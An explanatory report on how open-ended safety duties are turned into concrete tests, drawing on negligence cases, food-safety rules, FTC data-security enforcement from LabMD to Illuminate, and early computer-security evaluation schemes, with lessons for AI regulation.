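# How vague safety obligations get made concrete in fast-moving technical fields

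## Why are safety duties written vaguely, and what makes them testable?

Many safety laws impose open-ended duties, which set a goal or require a quality without specifying a test for it. Companies that hold personal data must keep "reasonable security", makers of medical devices must show that their products are "safe and effective", and in Britain a self-driving car must drive as well as a "careful and competent" human. An engineer cannot tell from these phrases what to measure or what result is good enough. Technical committees, judges, insurers and the firms themselves supply that detail over time. Their record in cybersecurity, medical devices and self-driving cars matters for developers of advanced AI models because much of the new law on AI is also open-ended.

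The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to use state-of-the-art measures to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann (2026) points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act contains no numeric threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Standards bodies and regulators are to work out the metrics and acceptable levels later.

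### Rules and standards

The usual explanation for this way of writing laws is economic. The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the choice by its timing. With a rule, officials decide before anyone acts what conduct is allowed: no driving above 55 miles per hour, say. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge fills in the content after the driver has acted. (Engineers use "standard" for nearly the opposite thing, a detailed technical document, so "open-ended duty" is the safer term for the legal kind.)

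Rules take more work to write than standards, because officials have to find out in advance how much care is appropriate, but they take less work to apply. Under a standard, every firm has to work out what the words require, usually with a lawyer, and a court has to work it out again when something goes wrong. People are also more likely to follow a rule, if they can easily learn what it requires, than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

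The choice between a precise rule and an open-ended duty therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the law. Suppose that a rule costs $1 million more to write than an open-ended duty but saves $5,000 in legal and expert fees each time somebody applies it. The rule pays for itself after 200 uses, which takes two years at 100 uses a year. If new technology makes the rule obsolete after eighteen months, it has had only 150 uses, and the open-ended duty would have cost less. A rule is more likely to be worthwhile for a hazard that thousands of firms face in much the same form, since under an open-ended duty they all pay to answer the same question. Software security changes quickly but also presents many firms with similar hazards, which is one reason why people still disagree about how to regulate it.

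### Two cases about tugboats

When legislators don't specify what a safety duty requires, American courts often rely on negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little care. The best-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York harbour readjusted the lines of a moored barge, the Anna C, and the lines gave way. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew that it was leaking. The barge's attendant had left the afternoon before. Was the owner careless to leave it unattended? Judge Learned Hand went through a century of earlier cases, found no general rule in them,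 and explained why there could be none. What an owner has to do depends on three quantities that vary with the place and the day: the probability P that the barge breaks loose, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures, but invented ones show how the formula works. Suppose an attendant costs $30 a day and a runaway barge would cause a $25,000 loss. At a quiet pier in calm weather, the chance of a breakaway might be 1 in 1,000 a day. P × L is then $25, less than the attendant's cost, so the owner may leave the barge unattended. In a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs move barges all day, the chance might be 1 in 200. P × L rises to $125, and leaving the barge unattended is negligent. Strictly, only the loss that an attendant would have prevented should count, and the court divided the damages accordingly.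 The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented, and none of the loss from the collision, which would have happened anyway.

The formula turns a vague duty into a comparison, but someone still has to estimate P and L. A judge could guess them for harbour barges from long experience. When a technology is new and has few accidents on record, opposing experts can put very different numbers into the formula and reach opposite answers.

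In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) refused to accept following the trade's usual practice as a complete defence, although that practice would be an easier yardstick. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather and met a gale off New Jersey. Each lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows took shelter because of the morning forecast, which was milder than the evening forecast of winds "becoming fresh to strong". The two tugs received neither forecast because the only radios aboard were the masters' private sets, which were out of order.

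The tug owner could fairly say that radios were not yet general equipment, since only one towing line supplied them. Hand granted that common practice is reasonable practice in most cases, but answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and plainly useful. He did not need to go so far, because some tugs carried sets and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. The dispute also shows that a precise rule can leave out equipment that matters. The federal statute on ship radio prescribed a transmitter, for calling for help, but these tugs lacked a receiver.

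*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts can consider them when deciding what is reasonable, regardless of what most developers do. By the same reasoning, a court may find that a published standard also lagged behind what was reasonable, so following one gives a developer only limited assurance.

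### The steps from duty to test

Hand's ruling identified radios as a safeguard but did not specify how good a set had to be, how often the crew should check it, or what record would prove that they had. A complete test must also answer those questions. The table sets out the seven steps for the tug and for a meat-processing plant.

| Step | What somebody has to settle | A tug's radio | A meat plant |
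|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The goal in law | Take reasonable care of the tow | Sell no contaminated meat |
| Hazard | What can go wrong | A gale that the crew does not know is coming | Bacteria that survive processing |
| Safeguard | The measure that reduces the risk | A receiver on board | Cooking |
| Test method | A written procedure that different people can follow | Tune in to the forecast before sailing | Take the temperature at the centre of each batch |
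| Pass mark | The result that separates acceptable from unacceptable | The whole forecast is audible | A minimum temperature |
| Evidence | The record that shows the result | An entry in the log | Temperature records, open to inspectors |
| Consequence | What follows from failing | The tug stays in port | The batch does not ship |

In the radio example, everything from the test method down is imaginary, and the court specified none of it in 1932. The meat column, which uses cooking as its example, follows a real scheme, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry processors in 1996. Until then, its inspectors had relied largely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which is a poor way to detect bacteria.

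Firms and regulators often stop partway down such a list. A company can buy a safeguard and describe it in a policy document without ever testing it. If a test has no pass mark, nobody has to act on the number it produces.

### Process and outcome

HACCP also illustrates a choice that recurs in all the later cases. Under an outcome requirement, the product must reach a stated level of safety, however the firm achieves it. Under a process requirement, the firm must carry out a procedure, such as a risk assessment, whatever the result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes the two by when regulators step in, which is at the planning stage for process requirements and at the output stage for outcome requirements. Regulators can also step in between these stages by prescribing the safeguard itself, such as a machine that every plant must install.

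Under HACCP the plant draws a flow chart of its production, lists the hazards at each stage, and picks the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, monitors the point, corrects any breach and keeps records. Regulators publish examples, but the plant chooses its own limits and can start work without having its plan approved. Inspectors can later read the plan, take samples and find the plant in violation.

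Coglianese and Lazer conclude that process requirements work best where firms differ greatly and regators have trouble measuring the outcome. These requirements leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks, and let firms look for cheaper or better solutions. The drawback they identify is that "good management" is ambiguous. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue similarly that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that regulators should prefer a flexible "leash". They add that a leash protects others only while a person holds it, so human oversight is also necessary. But when the outcome is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether a firm's process is doing any good.

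### Four routes

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, convene committees of firms, experts and officials to write consensus standards, which are voluntary until a law, a contract or a court relies on them. Committees are well suited to writing test methods because rival manufacturers benefit from getting the same reading from the same product. But committees can be slow, and the companies with the most at stake can afford to send the most people.

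Litigation includes private lawsuits and cases that regulators bring. A judge or an agency examines what one firm did, usually after some harm, and decides whether it was enough. Lawyers for other firms then read the decision for guidance. Litigation attaches consequences to failure from the start, but it produces a general test much less often. Barge owners learned from the Anna C case that they should keep someone aboard during daylight working hours, but the court did not decide whether they also needed someone aboard at night.

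Insurers take on part of a firm's losses in return for a premium, so they have a financial stake in how careful the firm is. They can charge a careless firm more, refuse to cover it, or require particular safeguards. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss.

Industry consensus is what firms come to treat as normal without a formal committee, through imitation, trade-association guides or public pledges. It can form quickly and among people who know the technology. However, *The T.J. Hooper* limits its value as a defence. Firms can also easily keep their pledges only in part. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research that found widespread partial compliance with the voluntary commitments leading AI firms made to the White House, and reporting that doubled as marketing.

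Most of what these routes produce binds nobody outside a particular contract or court case until a regulator adopts it. The most direct way for a regulator to do this is to cite a consensus standard in a regulation, so that a firm that departs from the standard breaks the law. A regulator can also leave the standard voluntary and reward firms that follow it. In the EU, a firm that follows a "harmonised" standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability claims if it has followed a named standard. An agency can also bind a single firm by writing the practices into a consent order, a settlement in which the firm accepts requirements without admitting fault. Any of these can include a third-party assessor, an outside body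 that checks the firm's product or procedures.

### When courts accept the firms' own routines

All four routes give firms some say in what their duty means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the effects of this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out much of what compliance involved. They responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which spread from firm to firm although the statutes did not explicitly require them. In time, judges began to treat merely having these measures as a sign that an employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law takes its content from the organisations it governs.

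Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge used a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In the trial courts, the share of opinions showing deference rose from between 20 and 30 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

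*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a case from 2000, shows how little a court could require of an employer's complaint procedure. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's procedure required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the company, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

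In the same 1,024 opinions, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) also found that employees were less likely to win when judges deferred to employers' policies. Each policy or procedure a judge accepted without examining it was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of even a partial victory for the employee. For each one the judge examined and found adequate, the odds were about 70 per cent lower. Employers' success was therefore linked almost as strongly to untested policies as to tested ones. Written opinions cannot show whether a policy influenced the judge or was used to justify a decision already made. But the link held among opinions by the same judge and was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to pro-employer judges looking for an excuse.

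Edelman (2016), in a later chapter with a co-author, put deference in 2014 at about 75 per cent of trial-court opinions and 49 per cent of appeals-court opinions. These figures are less reliable, partly because they come from only 164 opinions spread over three separate years. All the trial-court opinions were summary judgments (rulings without a full trial), in which deference was already more common. Two 1998 Supreme Court decisions had also made such procedures legally relevant by giving employers a defence against harassment claims.

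Some of the employers' measures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements that held employers accountable for hiring or promotion goals and timetables increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training had little effect.

The same pattern has appeared in technology law, although employment discrimination is very different from engineering and a court can inspect a brake more easily than a motive. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Waldman's account of how technology companies shaped privacy law in this way, and concludes that AI policy is subject to the same process. Replacing policies with numbers may not solve the problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* describes how a standardised metric, when separated from the setting in which people use a system, can give the appearance of compliance while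 the harm continues.

### Five questions for any test

Five questions help distinguish a real test from the kind of routine Edelman described. They apply equally to security checklists, pacemakers and driverless cars.

1. Does the test measure something tied to the harm? The existence of a complaint procedure is a poor measure of harassment.
2. Did someone fix the pass mark in advance? A firm that chooses it after seeing the result can always pass.
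3. Can an outsider repeat the test? That takes a written method and enough access to the product. For the most advanced AI models, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* holds, it means access to the model's internal parameters, its training data and the logs of earlier evaluations.
4. Does failure have a consequence, such as a recall, a fine, a lost contract or a delayed launch?
5. Does anyone revise the test as the technology changes? Meat inspectors were still sniffing carcasses long after scientists knew about bacteria.

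HACCP is fairly testable. Its limits concern contamination or something close to it, and inspectors can take their own samples. The plant must keep adulterated products off the market and keep evaluating whether its plan works. The weakness is that the plant sets its own pass mark, although it does so in advance.

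## How did enforcement cases turn "reasonable security" into a list of practices?

The United States has no general federal law on how companies must secure consumer data. Health care and banking have their own rules. Most other businesses fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, which acts mainly under the FTC Act of 1914. That law banned "unfair methods of competition" and left the agency to work out case by case what was unfair. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to make clear that the law also protected consumers. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, traced this history in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), after which the FTC had to rewrite its security orders.

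A company deceives consumers if it promises, say, "industry-standard" security and does not provide it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The second condition is usually easy to meet, since customers cannot inspect a company's servers. The FTC alleged only deception in its first security cases. A few years later it began to allege unfairness too, which let it pursue companies that had made no promises about security.

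### From complaint to consent order

A case usually begins after a breach. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, the FTC draws up a complaint listing what the company failed to do. Nearly every company then settles. Becker (2020) explains in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* that a business that has just lost its customers' data wants to limit the damage, so the FTC often publishes the complaint and the settlement on the same day.

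The settlement is a consent order, which traditionally lasts 20 years. The company must run a security programme, pay an outside assessor to check it every two years, and report to the FTC. The public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners make the order final. A company that refuses to settle gets a trial before an administrative law judge, who works inside the agency. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who issued the complaint, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court.

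Companies often pay no fine for a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court closed the route the FTC had used to seek money from first-time offenders in federal court, and the alternatives are slow. Breaking an FTC order is more expensive. In 2018 the maximum penalty was $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued.

### What the FTC objected to

There is no official list of unreasonable practices, but researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compiled one from FTC documents in *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (2024). They started with 306 consumer-protection cases that the FTC had tagged "privacy and security". They kept those that involved a software vulnerability or an outside intrusion, and excluded cases about stolen laptops, careless disposal or dishonest employees. They also excluded any case that relied on a second law, such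 as the children's privacy statute. This left 47 cases from 2002 to 2024.

Three of the 47 complaints concerned a specific false claim, such as a company saying it provided end-to-end encryption when it did not. The researchers read the other 44, sorted the alleged failures into categories, and checked their sorting with keyword searches. The table gives the main categories. A complaint usually lists several failures, so the same case can appear in many rows.

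| Alleged failure | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving well-known software flaws open to attack | 17 |
| Poor control or monitoring of network access | 14 |
| Not training staff | 12 |
| Not testing or auditing systems | 11 |
| Allowing weak passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data longer than necessary | 10 |
| No adequate written security programme | 10 |
| Giving staff access to data they did not need | 8 |
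| Not overseeing service providers | 8 |
| Installing software updates late | 5 |
| No process for handling outsiders' reports of flaws | 5 |
| No multifactor authentication | 3 |

Some of these categories are specific. Under testing and auditing, the FTC faulted companies for skipping penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and for never feeding a program random or invalid data to see how it behaved. Nine of the complaints about well-known flaws involved SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them.

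Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a security key, as well as a password. The three complaints about it all date from 2022 or later, by which time insurers were demanding it too. But the FTC had already listed two-factor authentication in its 2013 complaint against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as one of several login measures that the company could have required.

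The counts record what FTC lawyers chose to allege in the cases they chose to bring. They do not rank the causes of breaches, so a practice with three mentions may matter more than one with twenty.

### How a lapse became "unreasonable"

To call a failure unreasonable, the FTC had to show that the company should have known better. As evidence in an early complaint against the clothing company Guess, it said that security specialists had been warning about attacks on web applications since at least 1997 and that reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000. Against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, it cited publicly reported incidents since 2013 in which companies had exposed passwords by storing them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also cited its own 2018 complaint against Uber, which described the same mistake.

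The FTC also considered how much a fix would have cost. TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, stored login details unencrypted even though free software that could have secured them had been available since 2008.

This is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Warnings and earlier attacks help show how likely harm was, the sensitivity of the data helps show how serious it would be, and a free fix brings the burden of precaution close to zero. The Eleventh Circuit concluded that the FTC had evidently taken its standard from negligence law without saying so. The FTC did not need to put numbers into the formula because the risk in these cases clearly outweighed the burden. This reasoning works well against an old mistake with a cheap fix, but much less well against a new kind of attack that nobody has yet warned about or learned to stop.

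### A requirement that turned out to be wrong

Expert opinion can also change. In four complaints from 2008 to 2011 covered by the Atlantic Council study, the FTC faulted companies for not making people change their passwords periodically. It made the same criticism in its 2013 complaint against LabMD. In March 2016, Lorrie Cranor urged organisations on the FTC's technology blog to rethink the practice, because recent research suggested that it did not improve security. People forced to choose a new password often make a small, predictable change to the old one. No complaint in the study included this criticism after 2016.

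The FTC could correct itself by publishing a blog post and changing its practice, whereas a written regulation would have needed a formal amendment. But companies that had followed the earlier complaints had spent years annoying their employees with regular password changes for little or no benefit. An order is harder to revise than a complaint. If a 20-year order had prescribed those changes in 2008, it would have run until 2028.

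For most of this period, FTC orders avoided that problem by prescribing very little. The first order in the study, against Microsoft in 2002, required the company to identify risks to customers' information, design safeguards against them, and test those safeguards regularly, but left the choice of safeguards to Microsoft. Later orders repeated this language with modest additions, such as supervision of service providers from 2007 and secure software design for device makers from 2013. These were process requirements of the kind Coglianese and Lazer describe, and for 16 years no court struck one down.

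### LabMD

LabMD tested tissue samples for cancer. In 2005, against company policy, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and other files, on the billing manager's computer. LimeWire connected to a network where two to five million users at a time could download anything that others had marked for sharing. The manager had marked her whole documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, that folder contained a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

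Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and that copies had spread. LabMD removed LimeWire but refused to buy. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

In its August 2013 complaint, the FTC listed seven broad failures, among them untrained employees, outdated operating systems and the lack of any penetration tests, and alleged that "taken together" they amounted to unreasonable security. LabMD contested the complaint. After a hearing in 2015, the administrative law judge dismissed the case because the FTC's lawyers had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In July 2016 the commissioners overruled the judge. They held that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy, and that leaving the file exposed had been likely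 to cause further injury. They ordered LabMD, which was no longer operating, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least 20 years.

On 6 June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the order. The judges assumed, without deciding, that careless security can be an unfair practice. Their objection was that nobody could enforce the order, and they explained why by imagining an attempt:

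1. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x, and is therefore not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x. The FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees.
3. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no means of choosing between them. The FTC needs clear and convincing proof of a violation and cannot supply it.
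4. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then z. The court would end up helping to manage LabMD's business.

The penalties made this vagueness a constitutional problem, because a company that can be fined for each day it disobeys an order is entitled to know what it must do. The court thought a narrower order could have survived. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

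The ruling shows a difference between a statute and an order. American law allows a duty that applies to everyone to be vague, and Hand's negligence test also leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was "reasonable". An order to one company is supposed to settle the details, but the FTC had repeated the general duty in its order instead.

### Orders before and after the ruling

Andrew Smith, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, announced a change of approach in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). Orders would name specific safeguards, outside assessors would face closer scrutiny, and senior managers would have to take responsibility. Of the 14 post-*LabMD* orders that the Atlantic Council researchers read, 12 required penetration tests, eight required controls on access to data, and six required multifactor authentication.

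The FTC recently brought a case against Illuminate Education, which sells software that American schools use to keep student records. In December 2021, hackers got into its network with the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. They had free access for 13 days and took data on 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach. The agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) repeats the old argument about cost, describing the missing measures as readily available and relatively cheap.

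The table compares the FTC's final order against Illuminate (*Decision and Order*, June 2026) with the text of the LabMD order quoted in Boshell's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”*.

| Subject | LabMD order (2016) | Illuminate order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | A programme "reasonably designed to protect" personal information | A programme that "protects" it, with a list of minimum contents |
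| Logging in | Not specified | Multifactor authentication that resists phishing; codes by text message do not count |
| Encryption | Not specified | For stored data and for data sent over outside networks |
| Former employees | Not specified | Access ends within 30 days |
| Testing | "Regular testing or monitoring" | Vulnerability scans every four months and penetration tests every year |
| Management | A named employee is accountable | A named employee also reports to the board in writing every year |

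The rule on former employees would have blocked the login that the hackers used. The assessor's job has changed as well. According to Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, assessors under the earlier orders explained why the company's safeguards were appropriate and certified that the programme was working. Illuminate's assessor must look for gaps, list the evidence examined, and avoid relying mainly on management's statements. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor and demand the working papers.

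The order still leaves much to judgement, since Illuminate must assess "reasonably foreseeable" risks and fix serious flaws in a "timely" way. It specifies how often the company must run a penetration test but not what counts as a pass. If the testers break in, Illuminate must modify its programme in light of the results, but the order sets no deadline for fixing the flaw and doesn't require a second test to confirm the repair. An assessor could easily verify that a test took place, but two experts could still argue, as in the Eleventh Circuit's imaginary hearing, about whether the response was good enough.

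### Could companies have known?

The longest-running objection to this system is that companies learn what the law requires only when the FTC accuses them of breaking it. The hotel group Wyndham made that argument in court after hackers broke into its systems three times. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had missing firewalls, weak passwords and software too old to receive security updates. In 2015 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's authority over data security. It also rejected Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice, ruling that the statute's test, which weighs injury against benefits, gave the company enough warning that security this poor might be illegal.

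Becker thinks companies deserve better notice than that. The FTC treats no single practice as unlawful in itself, and a complaint alleges that several failures "taken together" were unreasonable, so readers cannot tell which of them mattered. The cases also depend heavily on hindsight. LabMD had firewalls, training, antivirus software and access controls, and Becker argues that the FTC gave it no credit for them because one unlikely risk had materialised. A company with far worse security may never hear from the FTC if nobody breaks in. The outside assessments do not help other firms either, because they reveal little and the public can get them only through freedom-of-information requests. Sperry (2020) wrote in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* that the changes in the FTC's new orders answered only a small part of the criticism.

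The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog gave a more favourable account in 2014, arguing that the settlements work as a "common law", the body of rules that judges build up from one decision to the next. The Atlantic Council researchers adopt this view, and there is good evidence for it. The FTC has made the same criticisms for two decades and cites its earlier complaints as precedents, as it did in the Drizly case. Companies that are not under an order read the settlements to decide what to do, and in 2015 the FTC turned the lessons into a guide called *Start with Security*.

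But a common-law judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. Most FTC settlements involve no judge, and a company may accept a doubtful claim because fighting it costs more. In the most thorough test of an FTC security case, the agency lost at two of the three stages. The precedents are also clearer about some practices than others. By 2020 any competent security manager could have expected the FTC to object to unencrypted Social Security numbers, but the complaints gave much less guidance on how many staff to train, how soon to install an update, or how thorough a penetration test had to be.

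Becker's criticism of how the FTC treated LabMD is weaker on the facts. The company had a policy against programs like LimeWire, yet one ran on an office computer for about three years and exposed thousands of patients' information for ten months. Edelman found that judges in employment cases too readily accepted this kind of evidence, a policy that nobody checks. Whatever the defects of its order, the FTC was right to consider what happened on the computer and not just the policy.

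### Private suits and state settlements

Customers can also sue after a breach, usually in a class action on behalf of everyone affected. Many of these suits fail because the plaintiffs can't show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people seeking damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself. Someone whose stolen data hasn't been misused yet may therefore have no case. In California, if a company's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft of certain data, residents can claim an amount set by law, originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, rather than prove the size of their loss.

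The suits that survive mostly settle before a judge or jury decides whether the company's security was reasonable. These settlements can be costly without adding much to the list of practices. In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million to settle claims over a breach and to spend another $150 million on security. A spending target gives other companies no safeguard to copy, and it is little evidence that customers' data became harder to steal.

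State attorneys general, who enforce their own consumer laws, more often combine payments with requirements. Maundrill (2026), in *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*, reports that the genetic-testing company agreed with 42 attorneys general to pay and to improve its data protection. In October 2026, New York and Connecticut settled for $2.7 million with a children's health network and its technology manager. According to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*, the states alleged that the two lacked "common" security measures, again arguing from what others do.

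Illuminate faced both state regulators and the FTC over the same breach. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, by Marashlian, reports that the company paid three states $5.1 million in penalties. The FTC's order was detailed but carried no penalty.

### How well the orders work as tests, and how fast they arrive

The newer orders do clearly better than the old ones on the five questions. Their safeguards respond to the way a particular breach happened. Some have a clear pass mark, such as closing a former employee's account within 30 days, but the penetration tests have none. An approved outsider checks the work, although other companies and the public learn little from the result. Once an order is in force, a company can be penalized for failing to meet it, and the duties are hard to escape. In December 2025 the FTC refused to reopen a 2021 order against Scott Zuckerman,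 a former seller of phone-surveillance apps who had complained that it burdened his new businesses, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (December 8-12, 2025)*.

It is unknown whether any of this made consumers safer. The Atlantic Council researchers did not compare breaches at companies under orders with breaches elsewhere. Some companies were still making the same mistakes after two decades of precedents. Complaints about unencrypted data run from 2005 to 2024, and the Illuminate complaint adds another. SQL injection, already an old problem in the FTC's earliest cases, was still turning up in 2023. These complaints cover only companies that the FTC caught, so they cannot show how many others improved.

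The slow pace of enforcement is one likely reason. Forty-seven cases in 22 years is about two a year, in an economy where almost every business holds personal data. Becker's broader count, which includes cases under other laws, reaches 70 between 1995 and early 2020, or roughly three a year. In 2019 the FTC's chairman told Congress that the agency had about 40 people working on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at its British counterpart. With so few staff, the FTC has to pick cases that it hopes other companies will notice.

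Each case is also slow. The appeals court ruled ten years after LabMD removed LimeWire from its computer, and the ruling left the FTC with no enforceable order. Illuminate settled without litigating, but its order took effect more than four years after the breach. That order will last ten years instead of the usual 20, which at least reduces the risk of enforcing obsolete advice.

The FTC can reach a new technology quickly because it doesn't have to wait for Congress, but it takes much longer to finish a case. In December 2025 it proposed an order against Illusory Systems, whose software moved cryptocurrency between networks. A coding error in that software had lost users more than $100 million in assets in 2022. The 1938 statute was broad enough to cover the loss, but one of the order's terms was new. It would require Illusory to have a way to quickly pause any system that makes irreversible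 transfers when the system behaves unexpectedly.

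## Did written security standards and checklists work?

The FTC developed its list of security practices breach by breach, while other bodies wrote their tests in advance. The US Defense Department published a formal test of computer security in 1983, almost twenty years before the earliest case in the Atlantic Council study, and card companies, standards institutes and the European Union have since written their own. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), reviewed this history for Microsoft in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. He says that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but that it has been "at best a partial success".

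### The Orange Book

When computers ran one job at a time, a military agency could protect its secrets by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing, which spread in the late 1960s, let many people use one computer at once. The Air Force's airlift command wanted people without security clearances to use a mainframe that occasionally handled classified missions, but no commercial product could reliably keep those users away from the classified information. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the government's response. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, so the account partly reflects the view of the companies that had to pass the government's test.

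The Orange Book defined ranked security classes. Government evaluators examined a product, decided which class it met, and added it to a public list. The table simplifies the requirements and adds up Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | What the product had to do | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Let users control who can open their files | 1 |
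| C2 | Also record what each user does, and clear old data from storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | Also label data by secrecy, and stop programs copying it to where less-cleared users can read it | 28 |
| B2 | Enforce the labels through a more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | Keep the security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Back the design with formal mathematical methods | 4 |

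Officials expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher levels. Few did, because commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels. Even the military struggled with them. In a Navy experiment, a system built on the underlying model was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of buyers. By then the government had lowered its expectations. Under a 1987 policy, agencies that handled national-security information were to use C2 products, and the number of evaluations rose.

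Companies also argued with evaluators about what the criteria meant. An official draft had named RACF, IBM's access-control software for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but RACF received a C1 rating, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. Other disputes were harder to foresee, such as whether a rule about "named objects" covered the channels that running programs use to communicate. In 1988 someone on the scheme's discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The evaluators lacked the shared vocabulary that the people who wrote the criteria had from years of working together, so a written method alone did not lead different people to the same result.

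A rating could also apply to a setup that hardly anybody used. Windows NT earned a C2 rating, but only on a computer with no network connection and no removable disks (Schneier, 2001, *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*).

### The Common Criteria

European countries had set up a rival scheme, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In 1999 governments agreed to replace both with the Common Criteria, which countries around the world now recognise. The new scheme gave companies more control over the test:

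1. The company writes a "security target", which lists the security functions it claims for the product and the conditions in which they hold.
2. It picks an accredited laboratory, negotiates a price and chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7.
3. The laboratory checks the product against the target.
4. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

The level shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its documents. A product that makes only modest claims can earn a high level if the examination is thorough, so a high level does not mean the product is hard to break into. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). The report cites a warning from the government's committee on national-security systems that being on the approved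 list does not by itself make a product secure.

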